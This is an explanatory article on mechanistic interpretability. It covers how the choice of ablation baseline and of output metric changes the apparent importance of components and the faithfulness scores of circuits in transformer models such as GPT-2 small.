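# How the choice of baseline distorts effect sizes in causal interventions on neural networks

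## What a causal intervention measures and what it is compared with

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Its main experimental tool is the causal intervention. A researcher replaces the activity of one *component* of the network while the network processes an input, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how much the output changes. A component can be a whole layer, a single neuron or something in between. If the output changes a lot, the component probably matters for the task. The replacement activity is called the *baseline*. Several baselines are in common use, and the same component can look far more important under one than under another.

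Most of these experiments use transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Each layer has *attention heads*, which move information between positions. A head working at one token takes in information only from that token and earlier ones, and adds its result to the stream. Each layer also has an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), a small network of neurons that transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied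 heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

### Three runs of the same model

In *activation patching*, the replacement comes from another run of the same model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with two prompts. In the *clean run*, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose correct answer is "Paris", and the researcher stores the activity of the components of interest. In the *corrupted run*, the model receives "The Colosseum is in", whose correct answer is "Rome". In a third run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activity with its stored value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets non-experts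 do this by dragging one grid cell onto another. In its demonstration, copying the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt is enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

Putting clean activity into a corrupted run, as in this example, is called *denoising*, and putting corrupted activity into a clean run is called *noising*. The same component can have an effect under one and none under the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show why with a toy circuit in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose component C produces the right answer only when A and B both supply the right signal. Noising A breaks the answer, but denoising A doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two signals, denoising A restores the answer, but noising A doesn't break it, because B is still intact. Denoising therefore tests whether a component's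 activity is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether that activity is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Researchers corrupt prompts in two main ways. In *token replacement*, they replace the key words with comparable ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In *Gaussian noising*, they keep the words but add random numbers to their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Zhang and Nanda used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Unlike the Colosseum prompt, whose answer is "Rome", a noised prompt has no answer of its own.

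The choice of altered prompt also limits what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching "The Colosseum is in" with activity from its Italian translation locates the components that deal with language, while patching with activity from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. Patching a component that behaves identically on both prompts has no effect, even if the model's output depends on it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, states that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". Its experiments used two kinds of altered prompt, one with a different symbol for the correct option and one with different content.

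### What goes in the component's place

An *ablation* is an intervention meant to remove information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines the usual kinds. Each replaces A(x), the activity of component A on input x, with something else and does not alter how the rest of the model computes.

| Ablation | What replaces A(x) | What it deletes | What it keeps or adds |
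|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything in the activity, including its usual average level | Keeps nothing |
| Mean | The average of A over a reference dataset | Whatever varies across that dataset | Keeps whatever is constant across it |
| Resample | A(x′), for a random other input x′ | Whatever is specific to x | Keeps what all the inputs share; adds the specifics of x′ |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched, altered version of x | The difference between the two prompts | Keeps everything the two prompts share; adds the altered detail |
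| Optimal | The constant a* that gives the lowest average loss | Whatever is specific to x | Adds whatever a single fixed value can convey |

Noising with a token-replaced prompt is the same operation as counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson class it as a *partial* ablation because the replacement still depends on the input x and may contain useful information about it. The other four are *total* ablations because the replacement is statistically independent of x.

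Zero is the simplest baseline but the hardest to defend. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). They found a *circuit*, a subset of components that performs the task, made up of 26 attention heads. Zero ablation gave them noisy results. They note that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, so removing that average can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to names.

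"Interpretability in the Wild" uses mean ablation. What this removes depends on which sentences the mean is taken over, so two studies that both report "mean ablation" can have removed different information. Averaging a head's output over many sentences removes the particular name that the head passes on but preserves the fact that it passes on a name. Averaging over indirect object identification (IOI) sentences would also have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, because this is true of every such sentence, and the model needs that fact to solve the task. The paper therefore averages over sentences with three unrelated names. It takes a separate average for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

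*Causal scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022), which proposes a method for testing interpretability hypotheses, cautions against replacing a component's output with either zero or its mean. Both replacements can push the network *out of distribution*, into internal states unlike those it produces on ordinary data, since even the average of many plausible states may not be plausible itself. Both are also constants, so they remove variation. The paper describes a hypothetical model trained with dropout, which switches off components at random during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, and a spare module M3 takes over when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero activates M3, so performance hardly drops and M2 appears to have done nothing. Resample ablation instead gives the model M2's output from a different input, and performance falls because M2 still seems active but its signal is wrong.

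Li and Janson object to resampling because of this wrong signal. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input x. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat x as some other input or puts later components into states that did not occur in training. Optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least average damage, keeps spoofing as low as a total ablation can. When a replacement is random and independent of the input, its expected damage is an average over constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. Since the best constant carries no information about x, Li and Janson attribute any damage above this minimum to spoofing. This excess is large on the IOI task, where optimal ablation does about a ninth of the damage that zero ablation does for the median component.

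The two arguments conflict over the spare module. If setting M2 to zero activates M3 and preserves the model's performance, the least damaging constant must do at least as well, so optimal ablation would also show little effect from removing M2. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question of how well the model could do without the component, but it is a poor guide to what the model uses when nobody intervenes.

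### Scores for the output

A researcher must also decide how to measure the change in output. The *logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small averages a logit difference of 3.56 on IOI sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Another measure is the *probability* of the right name, which averages only 49% because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares entire output distributions. If P(t) is the probability of token t in the clean run and Q(t) its probability in another run, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge, whether or not the differences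 involve the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, so a component's contribution to it is roughly fixed. Components that raise both names' logits equally don't change it. Probability is exponential in the logits, so adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda observed that if corruption has already pushed the right answer's probability close to zero, a component that works against that answer can barely lower it further.

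To make results comparable, researchers usually rescale them as *normalised recovery*:

normalised recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patched run did no better than the corrupted one, and 1 means full recovery. Suppose the clean logit difference is 4, the corrupted one is −4 and the patched one is 2. Recovery is then 6/8, or 75%. If a patch instead breaks the model so that it scores both names equally, the logit difference is 0 and recovery is 50%, although the patch supplied no correct information. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the individual logits to catch such cases. Recovery can also exceed 100% or fall below zero, so it is not a true proportion.

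### An effect is a contrast between two states

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a component n as a subtraction:

effect of n = L(clean prompt, with n at its value from the reference prompt) − L(clean prompt, untouched)

Here L is the chosen metric. Both terms are needed, as an invented example shows. Suppose the activity of a head H is a single number that the model adds to its output score. H has the value 5 on the prompt of interest, 4 on average over the dataset, and 6 on some other input. Zero ablation lowers the score by 5, mean ablation lowers it by 1, and resampling from that other input raises it by 1. The three measurements differ in size and even in direction, although the model is linear and nothing has gone out of distribution, so the importance of H has a definite size only once the researcher specifies the second state.

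In a real network, a patching effect also depends on the state of the other components. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect includes interaction terms, and that in the IOI circuit these terms can hide a component or inflate its apparent effect. Kousar and Zia (2026) note in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* that papers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit.

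### The same problem in input attribution

Researchers who study which parts of an *input* drive a prediction had to choose baselines earlier. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan presented integrated gradients, a method that gives each pixel of an image a share of the credit for a classifier's output. They reasoned that blaming a cause means comparing the outcome with one in which the cause is absent, so their method needs a reference input to represent absence. For images they suggested a black one. The shares add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output on the image minus the output on the reference, so the reference affects the total to be shared out. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee noted that with a black reference, black pixels get no credit even when they make up the object. In their medical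 example, a reference of all zeros treats a blood sugar of zero as missing data and gives it no importance, although that level would be fatal.

Deleting pixels to check such methods gives the model unfamiliar inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they retrained the network from scratch on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images and not from lost information. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the model before measuring the damage. However, the retrained model is no longer the one under study. This rules the test out for work on internal components, because a network trained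 from scratch may not contain the same head with the same function.

Later work found problems even with retraining. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance maps before running ROAR. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) returned to deleting pixels without retraining and found that the ranking of attribution methods changed with the colour, noise or blur that replaced the pixels. They proved that the best method depends on the baseline even for a linear model. Among the existing baselines they tested, those that removed more information also tended to produce stranger images.

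### Four claims that a study can make

A study that reports effects may make any of four kinds of claim. A claim about *sign* is that a component helps or hinders the task. For example, Wang and colleagues found three heads whose direct contribution raises the logit difference on IOI sentences and two, in the last two layers, that lower it. A claim about *ordering* is that one component matters more than another. A claim about *location* is that the effects are concentrated in a particular place, such as the middle layers at the last token of a landmark's name. A claim about *size* is about how large an effect is, for example that replacing a head halves the logit difference.

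These claims can fail separately. If a new baseline doubles every effect, only the sizes change. If it shifts every effect by the same amount, the order stays the same but some signs may flip. A new baseline can also change the order without changing any signs. If the invented model had another head, G, with a value of 3 on the prompt and an average of 0, zero ablation would rank H first, by 5 to 3, but mean ablation would rank G first, by 3 to 1. Some studies leave out the sign from the start. Kramár and colleagues, for example, rank components by the absolute value of the effect, so the ranking doesn't show whether a highly ranked component helped or hindered.

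## One attention head, six replacement values

Li and Janson measured how much a component's apparent importance changes when only the baseline changes. They ablated each of GPT-2 small's 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 MLPs) in turn on the IOI task, using six different replacements: zero, mean, resample, counterfactual, optimal and *counterfactual mean ablation*. The last uses an average over prompts in which random other names replace the original ones.

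They measure damage, or loss, as the KL divergence between the full and ablated models' predictions, averaged over sentences. KL divergence is never negative, even when an ablation makes the right name more probable, so the comparison can show changes in size and ordering but not in sign.

For mean ablation, Li and Janson averaged each component's activity over 20,000 sentences, separately for each token position. IOI sentences differ in length, so the average at the last position of the longest sentence would come from that sentence alone and identify it. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence. For resampling, they cut the other sentence to length or padded it on the left. For optimal ablation, they started from the means and adjusted them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the values in the direction that lowers the loss.

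### A missing message and a wrong one

Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deletion (lost information) and spoofing (false or inconsistent information) with a classifier that has only two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on component A to tell them apart. It assigns probability 1 to the first label on x and to the second label on x′. If the model lost A's information and responded optimally, it would assign each label 0.5, and the divergence from its original answer would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts A(x′) while the model is processing x, the model assigns the correct label probability 0 and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions remove what A conveyed about x, but the second also supplies a wrong answer.

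Nothing in the second case is out of distribution. A(x′) is a normal value and is consistent with the model's other internal values. A check for unfamiliar internal states would therefore miss this kind of spoofing. Li and Janson also consider such a check too strict for internal components. A neuron's value is usually almost predictable from the others in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that the model never produces on its own. The combination does harm only if later components react to the difference.

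### Why the best constant sets a floor

Let M(X) be the model's ordinary output on input X, and M(X, a) its output when component A has the fixed value a. The average damage from that value is

g(a) = E[KL(M(X) ‖ M(X, a))]

where E is the average over the inputs of the task. Optimal ablation uses a\*, the value at which g is smallest.

No total ablation can do less average damage than always using a\*. A total ablation draws its replacement independently of X, so the trials that draw a particular value a still have an ordinary sample of the task's inputs, and their average damage is g(a). The overall damage is therefore an average of g over the values drawn, which is at least g(a\*). If resampling chose equally often between two values with average damages of 0.2 and 0.6, its average damage would be 0.4, whereas always using the first value would give 0.2. Zero and mean ablation are special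 cases in which every draw gives the same value.

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on X and could in principle do less damage than any constant. It also applies only to the exact optimum, a\*. There is no formula for a\*, and gradient descent only approximates it, so the reported optimal-ablation losses may be slightly too high.

### Sizes and rankings for 156 components

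| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, resampling between five and six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. A paper that reports the effect under only one of these methods leaves its size uncertain by nearly a factor of ten.

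The last column gives each method's rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, which is 1 if the two methods put the components in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Li and Janson chose counterfactual ablation as the reference because its matched prompts share most of their words, so the replacement seldom conflicts with the rest of the sentence. Zero ablation has a much lower correlation than the other methods. Mean ablation and resampling have almost equal correlations, although resampling gives larger losses.

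Counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth, however, and Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation measures deletion better. The 0.907 figure shows that two methods with different weaknesses rank the components similarly. Because it covers all 156 components, it doesn't show how well the methods agree about the few that matter most.

The resampling figures depend partly on the dataset. IOI sentences come from several templates, so a random other sentence can differ at nearly every position, not only in its names. Li and Janson also studied the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. All its prompts share one template. When Li and Janson ablated everything outside a circuit found by automated search, resampling gave 6.7 times the loss of mean ablation on IOI (1.779 against 0.264) but only 1.7 times on Greater-Than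 (0.056 against 0.033).

### A component with a mean and a variance

A small calculation shows why zero ablation can change the order of components while resampling preserves it. Suppose that a component's activity is a single number A, with mean m and variance v over the inputs of the task. The readout is linear: the output is A plus other terms that don't depend on A. The loss is the squared difference between the original output and the ablated one. Replacing A with a constant a then costs

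E[(A − a)²] = v + (m − a)²

The first term is the variation that any constant loses. The second is the penalty for choosing a constant away from the mean.

- Zero ablation sets a = 0 and costs m² + v.
- Mean ablation sets a = m and costs v.
- Resampling replaces A with an independent draw A′ from the same distribution. It costs E[(A − A′)²] = 2v, because the variances of A and A′ add up.

Mean ablation and resampling give different results even though the resampled values average to m. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair in language models, explains that mean ablation inserts the average activity, while resampling inserts many different values and averages their effects. Each inserted value adds its own error, and because the errors are squared, they don't cancel.

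Three invented components show what happens to a ranking:

| Component | Mean m | Variance v | Zero (m² + v) | Mean (v) | Resample (2v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| R | 6 | 0.25 | 36.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

P has four times the variance of Q, and its effect is four times as large under both mean ablation and resampling. Zero ablation inflates both effects and shrinks P's lead to 3%. R is the same as Q except for a higher mean, which puts it well ahead of P under zero ablation, although R contributes only a quarter as much to the differences between inputs. Zero ablation reverses the order of two components when the lower-variance component's squared mean exceeds the other's by more than the difference in their variances. Here, a mean of 5.1 would be enough to put R ahead of P. A component with mean m and no variance would have an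 effect of m² under zero ablation and none under mean ablation, which is one way an attribution can vanish when the baseline changes.

This model fits some of the GPT-2 results. It predicts that mean ablation and resampling rank components identically, and the two agree with counterfactual ablation to almost the same degree. It also predicts that resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation. The median shares are 33.0% and 17.7%, a factor of about 1.9, though dividing medians of ratios gives only an approximate factor.

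The simplified model predicts that replacing a component with its mean or with the optimal constant should give the same loss, because Li and Janson show that the mean is the optimal constant when the readout is linear and the loss is squared error. In GPT-2 small, however, the optimal constant increases the loss by only a third as much as the mean does for the median component. The rest of the increase under mean ablation must come from features that the simplified model leaves out, such as later layers that respond nonlinearly or a loss that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

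### Is all of the excess spoofing?

Li and Janson claim that spoofing causes all of the excess over the optimal-ablation loss. This is partly true by construction, because every total ablation removes all the information that A carries about the input.

In the small model, however, the excess has two causes. Resampling adds v because it supplies another input's signal, which is false information. Zero ablation adds m² because it removes a fixed offset that the rest of the network depends on. This leaves the network badly calibrated but doesn't supply evidence for any other input. Both effects can be defined as "spoofing", but the word fits the effect of resampling much better.

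The loss that remains under optimal ablation is also not always due to deletion alone. Li and Janson acknowledge that a component may normally send such a strong and exact signal that no value can represent "unknown". For example, if later layers respond only to whether A is positive or negative, nearly every constant favours one answer over the other.

The comparison with counterfactual ablation gives better evidence that false information causes much of the loss. Counterfactual ablation keeps whatever the two prompts share, so it cannot delete more than a constant does. Yet its average loss is more than eight times that of optimal ablation (0.0296 against 0.0035). For half of the components, its loss is at most an eighth higher, so nearly all of the gap comes from the other half. Heads that pass on a name are plausible contributors, because the altered prompt makes them pass on the wrong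 one.

*The Hydra Effect* instead favors resampling, which it calls "probably the most principled" method because every replacement is a set of values that the network really produces. Such values are more likely to preserve peculiarities such as the few unusually large activations found in language models. Researchers can also choose which inputs to resample from and so hold other properties of the text constant. These advantages help keep a component's own activity realistic, but a realistic value can still carry the wrong name.

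### What a fitted constant can hide or supply

Optimal-ablation loss may also be low because the constant, chosen to best preserve the model's predictions, itself helps the model do the task. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes that fixing a neuron at a constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the biases, or fixed offsets, of the next layer. Optimal ablation is therefore much like deleting a component and then refitting some biases on the task. Li and Janson point out that some methods for shrinking networks similarly replace the part they remove with a trained constant.

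A head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers at each position, and a linear map spreads them over the 768 numbers of the residual stream. Li and Janson fitted the constant in place of those 64 numbers, so it can only write in directions that the head itself can use.

Like an average over IOI sentences, a constant within those limits can still carry information that holds throughout the task, such as that the next word is a name. Suppose a head only makes the model answer with some name, no matter which. A constant fitted on IOI sentences could do the same, and the head's optimal-ablation loss would be close to zero. That loss correctly measures how much the head helps to tell one IOI sentence from another, but not what the head contributes to the task as a whole. Optimal ablation may be worse than mean ablation in this respect, because it searches for values that lower the loss.

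The constant can also hide real dependence on the head by activating other components. Li and Janson accept that optimal ablation may elicit mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant duplicates would waste the model's capacity. The argument is weak for the IOI task, where Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the main name-passing heads are ablated.

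Li and Janson also tested whether the constants could perform the task on their own. They ablated everything outside a circuit, and compared circuits found by automated search with random circuits of similar size. The IOI circuits had 400 to 500 of the model's 32,491 connections. If the constants amounted to retraining, the random circuits should have done well too.

| IOI circuits | Mean ablation | Optimal ablation |
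|---|---|---|
| Random circuit, loss | 4.529 | 2.723 |
| Circuit found by search, loss | 0.264 | 0.176 |

The fitted constants lowered the loss of random circuits by 40%, but these circuits still had about 15 times the loss of the circuit found by search. On Greater-Than the factor was 31 (0.900 against 0.029). Li and Janson fitted the constants for only 200 batches in this test, compared with 10,000 in a full run. In a smaller check, further training did little to lower the random circuits' loss.

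This shows that constants can't replace most of the model's components, but it is less informative about replacing a single one. When a researcher ablates one head and leaves the other 155 components intact, the constant replaces very little of the computation, and any backup heads are still available.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, used optimal ablation to search for circuits, with two changes that affect this objection. It fitted each component's constant in advance, whereas Li and Janson fitted the constants together with the circuit, because the best value for one component depends on which others are missing. It also minimised the ordinary prediction loss on the task's text. Li and Janson instead penalised any departure from the full model's predictions, partly because a reduced model can predict the right answers better than the full one, for example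 by losing a part that hinders the task. Fitting a constant to the right answers can likewise make the ablated model outperform the full one.

*MIB* stopped training when the loss on separate validation data no longer improved. This prevents a constant from memorising the training prompts, but the constant can still encode facts that are true of every prompt in the task, since those facts also hold in the validation data.

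### The most common value as a baseline

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed a constant that does not need to be fitted to the loss. Their method, *peak ablation*, sorts a neuron's values over a dataset into narrow bins and uses the centre of the fullest bin. They suggest that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that moving away from this value adds noise to the residual stream. Like Li and Janson, they divide the damage into lost information and added disturbance, and expect only the disturbance to depend on the constant.

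Most of the neurons examined have values spread symmetrically around zero, so zero, the mean and the peak nearly coincide. A minority have asymmetric values. Suppose one of these takes the value −2 on 60% of inputs and +2 on the rest. Its mean is −0.4, a value it never takes, and its peak is −2. In the linear model above, mean ablation would give a mean squared error of 3.84 and peak ablation 6.4, because the peak is exactly right on most inputs but off by 4 on the others. Under that model's assumptions, peak ablation can never have a lower error than mean ablation, so if it does better in a real network, the assumptions don't hold there.

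Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in four models, in steps of 10%, and measured how often each model's top prediction was right. The results for Mistral 7B, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa Large, which fills in hidden tokens, were as follows:

| Replacement | Mistral, 50% ablated | Mistral, 90% ablated | RoBERTa, 50% ablated | RoBERTa, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
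| Peak | 51.3% | 11.7% | 52.6% | 6.4% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 10.8% | 51.1% | 10.5% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% | 48.7% | 11.2% |
| Best of three resampling methods | 27.0% | 7.4% | 24.8% | 7.6% |

Without ablation, Mistral scored 60.1% and RoBERTa 73.0%. Peak ablation did the least damage to Mistral at both the 50% and 90% levels. In RoBERTa it did the least damage at 50%, but at 90% it did more than zero ablation, mean ablation and even the best resampling method. In a vision transformer, an image classifier, the three constants (zero, mean and peak) did not differ significantly. The poor results for resampling are weak evidence about the method that Li and Janson tested, because Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, most of which are much stranger than another sentence from the same task.

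Even the choice between zero and the mean depends on how the network was trained. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* reports that, in small image classifiers trained with dropout, zero did less damage than the mean. In classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights, another common method, the results were mixed and the mean sometimes did better. The dropout result fits Li and Janson's explanation that a network whose components often output zero during training learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is absent. In such a network, zero ablation accurately measures the effect of deleting a component. But dropout also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes the function of any one of them harder to isolate.

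## How a circuit's score depends on the way it is averaged

Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it at once, rather than a single component, and measuring what share of the model's performance remains. This share is the circuit's *faithfulness*. In the best-known example, the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, and the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's value.

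The circuit keeps each of its 26 heads only at certain token positions, or 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs untouched. They warned that a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that make the right name less likely, matched the full model about as well as the 26-head circuit did.

### Six choices behind one percentage

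Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with different methods. They describe any such test by the six choices it involves. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made all six the same way.

| Choice | Options | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or features | Not varied |
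| Component type | Nodes (a component's whole output), edges (the connection from one component to another) or branches (whole paths from input to output) | Edges gave much higher scores than nodes; branches not tested |
| Value | Zero, mean, resample or noise | Resampling gave lower scores than the mean; zero and noise not tested |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Ignoring the specified positions lowered the score |
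| Direction | Noising or denoising | Not varied |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Not varied |

Miller and colleagues argue that scores are sensitive to all six choices, but their IOI test varied only three.

The result for edges is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating nodes. Node ablation leaves all the connections between the remaining heads intact, including those outside the circuit. Edge ablation replaces these extra connections with average values. This raised the score, though one might expect it to do the opposite, and at the specified token positions the median was well over 100%. On balance, then, the replacement strengthened the preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because this version of the test best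 matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.

Resampling lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more sentences than the original test, which used about seven per template. The mean of a few sentences still contains traces of their particular names, so it lies between resampling and a true mean. If the logit difference were a linear function of the replaced activity, those traces would cancel out over many prompts and the average score would stay the same. Because the score rises, some nonlinear part of the model must be turning the traces into a weaker preference for the right name. This may happen through attention, which stray names can pull towards the wrong word.

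Even the mix of sentences affects the result, because the circuit scored higher on sentences that mention the giver first, like the one about John and Mary, than on those that mention the recipient first.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Respecting this circuit's token positions lowered its score, unlike on IOI. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the entire model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as often as chance. When they resampled the entire model, it was never right, because the replacement activity always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but this is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense and is little evidence of whether the circuit was correct. Miller and colleagues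 note that the result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact.

### The ratio of averages and the average of ratios

There are two natural ways to turn logit differences into a percentage. Let f be the full model's logit difference on a prompt and c the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged c and f over all prompts and then divided:

ratio of averages = average(c) / average(f)

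The alternative is to divide first, prompt by prompt, and then average:

average of ratios = average(c / f)

Two invented prompts show how far apart these can be:

| | Full model f | Circuit c | c / f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2 | 537.5% |

For the same model and circuit, the ratio of averages is 2/2.05, or about 98%, while the average of ratios is about 538%.

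The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the per-prompt ratios, with each prompt weighted by its f. Prompt 1 gets 97.6% of the weight and prompt 2 gets 2.4%. The average of ratios gives them equal weight, so a prompt on which the model barely prefers one name over the other can dominate the result.

Still, 98% is not a good description of the circuit, because the circuit falls short by 1 on the first prompt and overshoots by 0.9 on the second, and the two errors nearly cancel. The average absolute error is 0.95, almost half of the model's average logit difference. The ratio of averages hides this kind of disagreement between circuit and model, which the average of ratios exaggerates.

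A small denominator can also easily change sign. If the full model scored the wrong name slightly higher on prompt 2, with f at −0.1 instead of 0.1, that prompt's ratio would be −1,000%. The average of ratios would drop from 538% to −463%, while the ratio of averages would only move from 98% to 103%. This can easily happen on real data, since GPT-2 small scores the wrong name higher on 0.7% of IOI sentences and f must be close to zero on some others.

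When Miller and colleagues switched from the first formula to the second, the IOI score rose substantially. Some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. For example, if the circuit's logit difference is 3 and the full model's is 0.015, the score is 20,000%. Small denominators explain most of these outliers, but they less easily explain the spread among ordinary prompts. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points. So even though the circuit matches the model on average, it differs widely from the model on many individual prompts.

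Both formulas are still in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as a ratio of averages, and *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines it as an average of ratios. Unlike the calculation behind the 87% figure, both definitions first subtract the fully ablated model's score from c and f, which also changes the percentage. With f = 4 and c = 3, the plain ratio is 75%. The adjusted ratio is 2/3, or 67%, if the fully ablated model scores 1, and 4/5, or 80%, if it scores −1. *Same Task, Different Circuits* states that this adjustment typically keeps faithfulness between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

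### Scores above 100% and below zero

Faithfulness, like normalised recovery, can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. A score of 150% means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Either the ablation removed parts that suppressed the right answer, or the replacement values themselves favoured it. In both cases the circuit behaves differently from the model. A negative plain ratio means that the circuit favours the wrong answer where the model favours the right one, or the reverse. Scores far above and below 100% can cancel out, so an average near 100% is reassuring only if few prompts have such scores.

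*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Taken alone, this threshold would also pass a circuit that recovers 150%, because it has no upper limit. The paper reports values above 100% as overshoot instead of capping them, so readers can at least see the problem.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scores the 26-head IOI circuit and three circuits found by automated search. ACDC removes connections one at a time if this barely changes the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The scores below are ratios of averages after subtracting the fully ablated model's score, so they are not directly comparable with the 87% figure.

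| IOI circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The circuits rank differently when the baseline changes. The Edge Pruning circuit's score is the furthest from 1 under mean ablation and the closest to 1 under resampling. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the sizes of the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits by their scores under resampling, which favours these two in that column. But this kind of selection is also how a circuit can come to fit the ablation used to find it.

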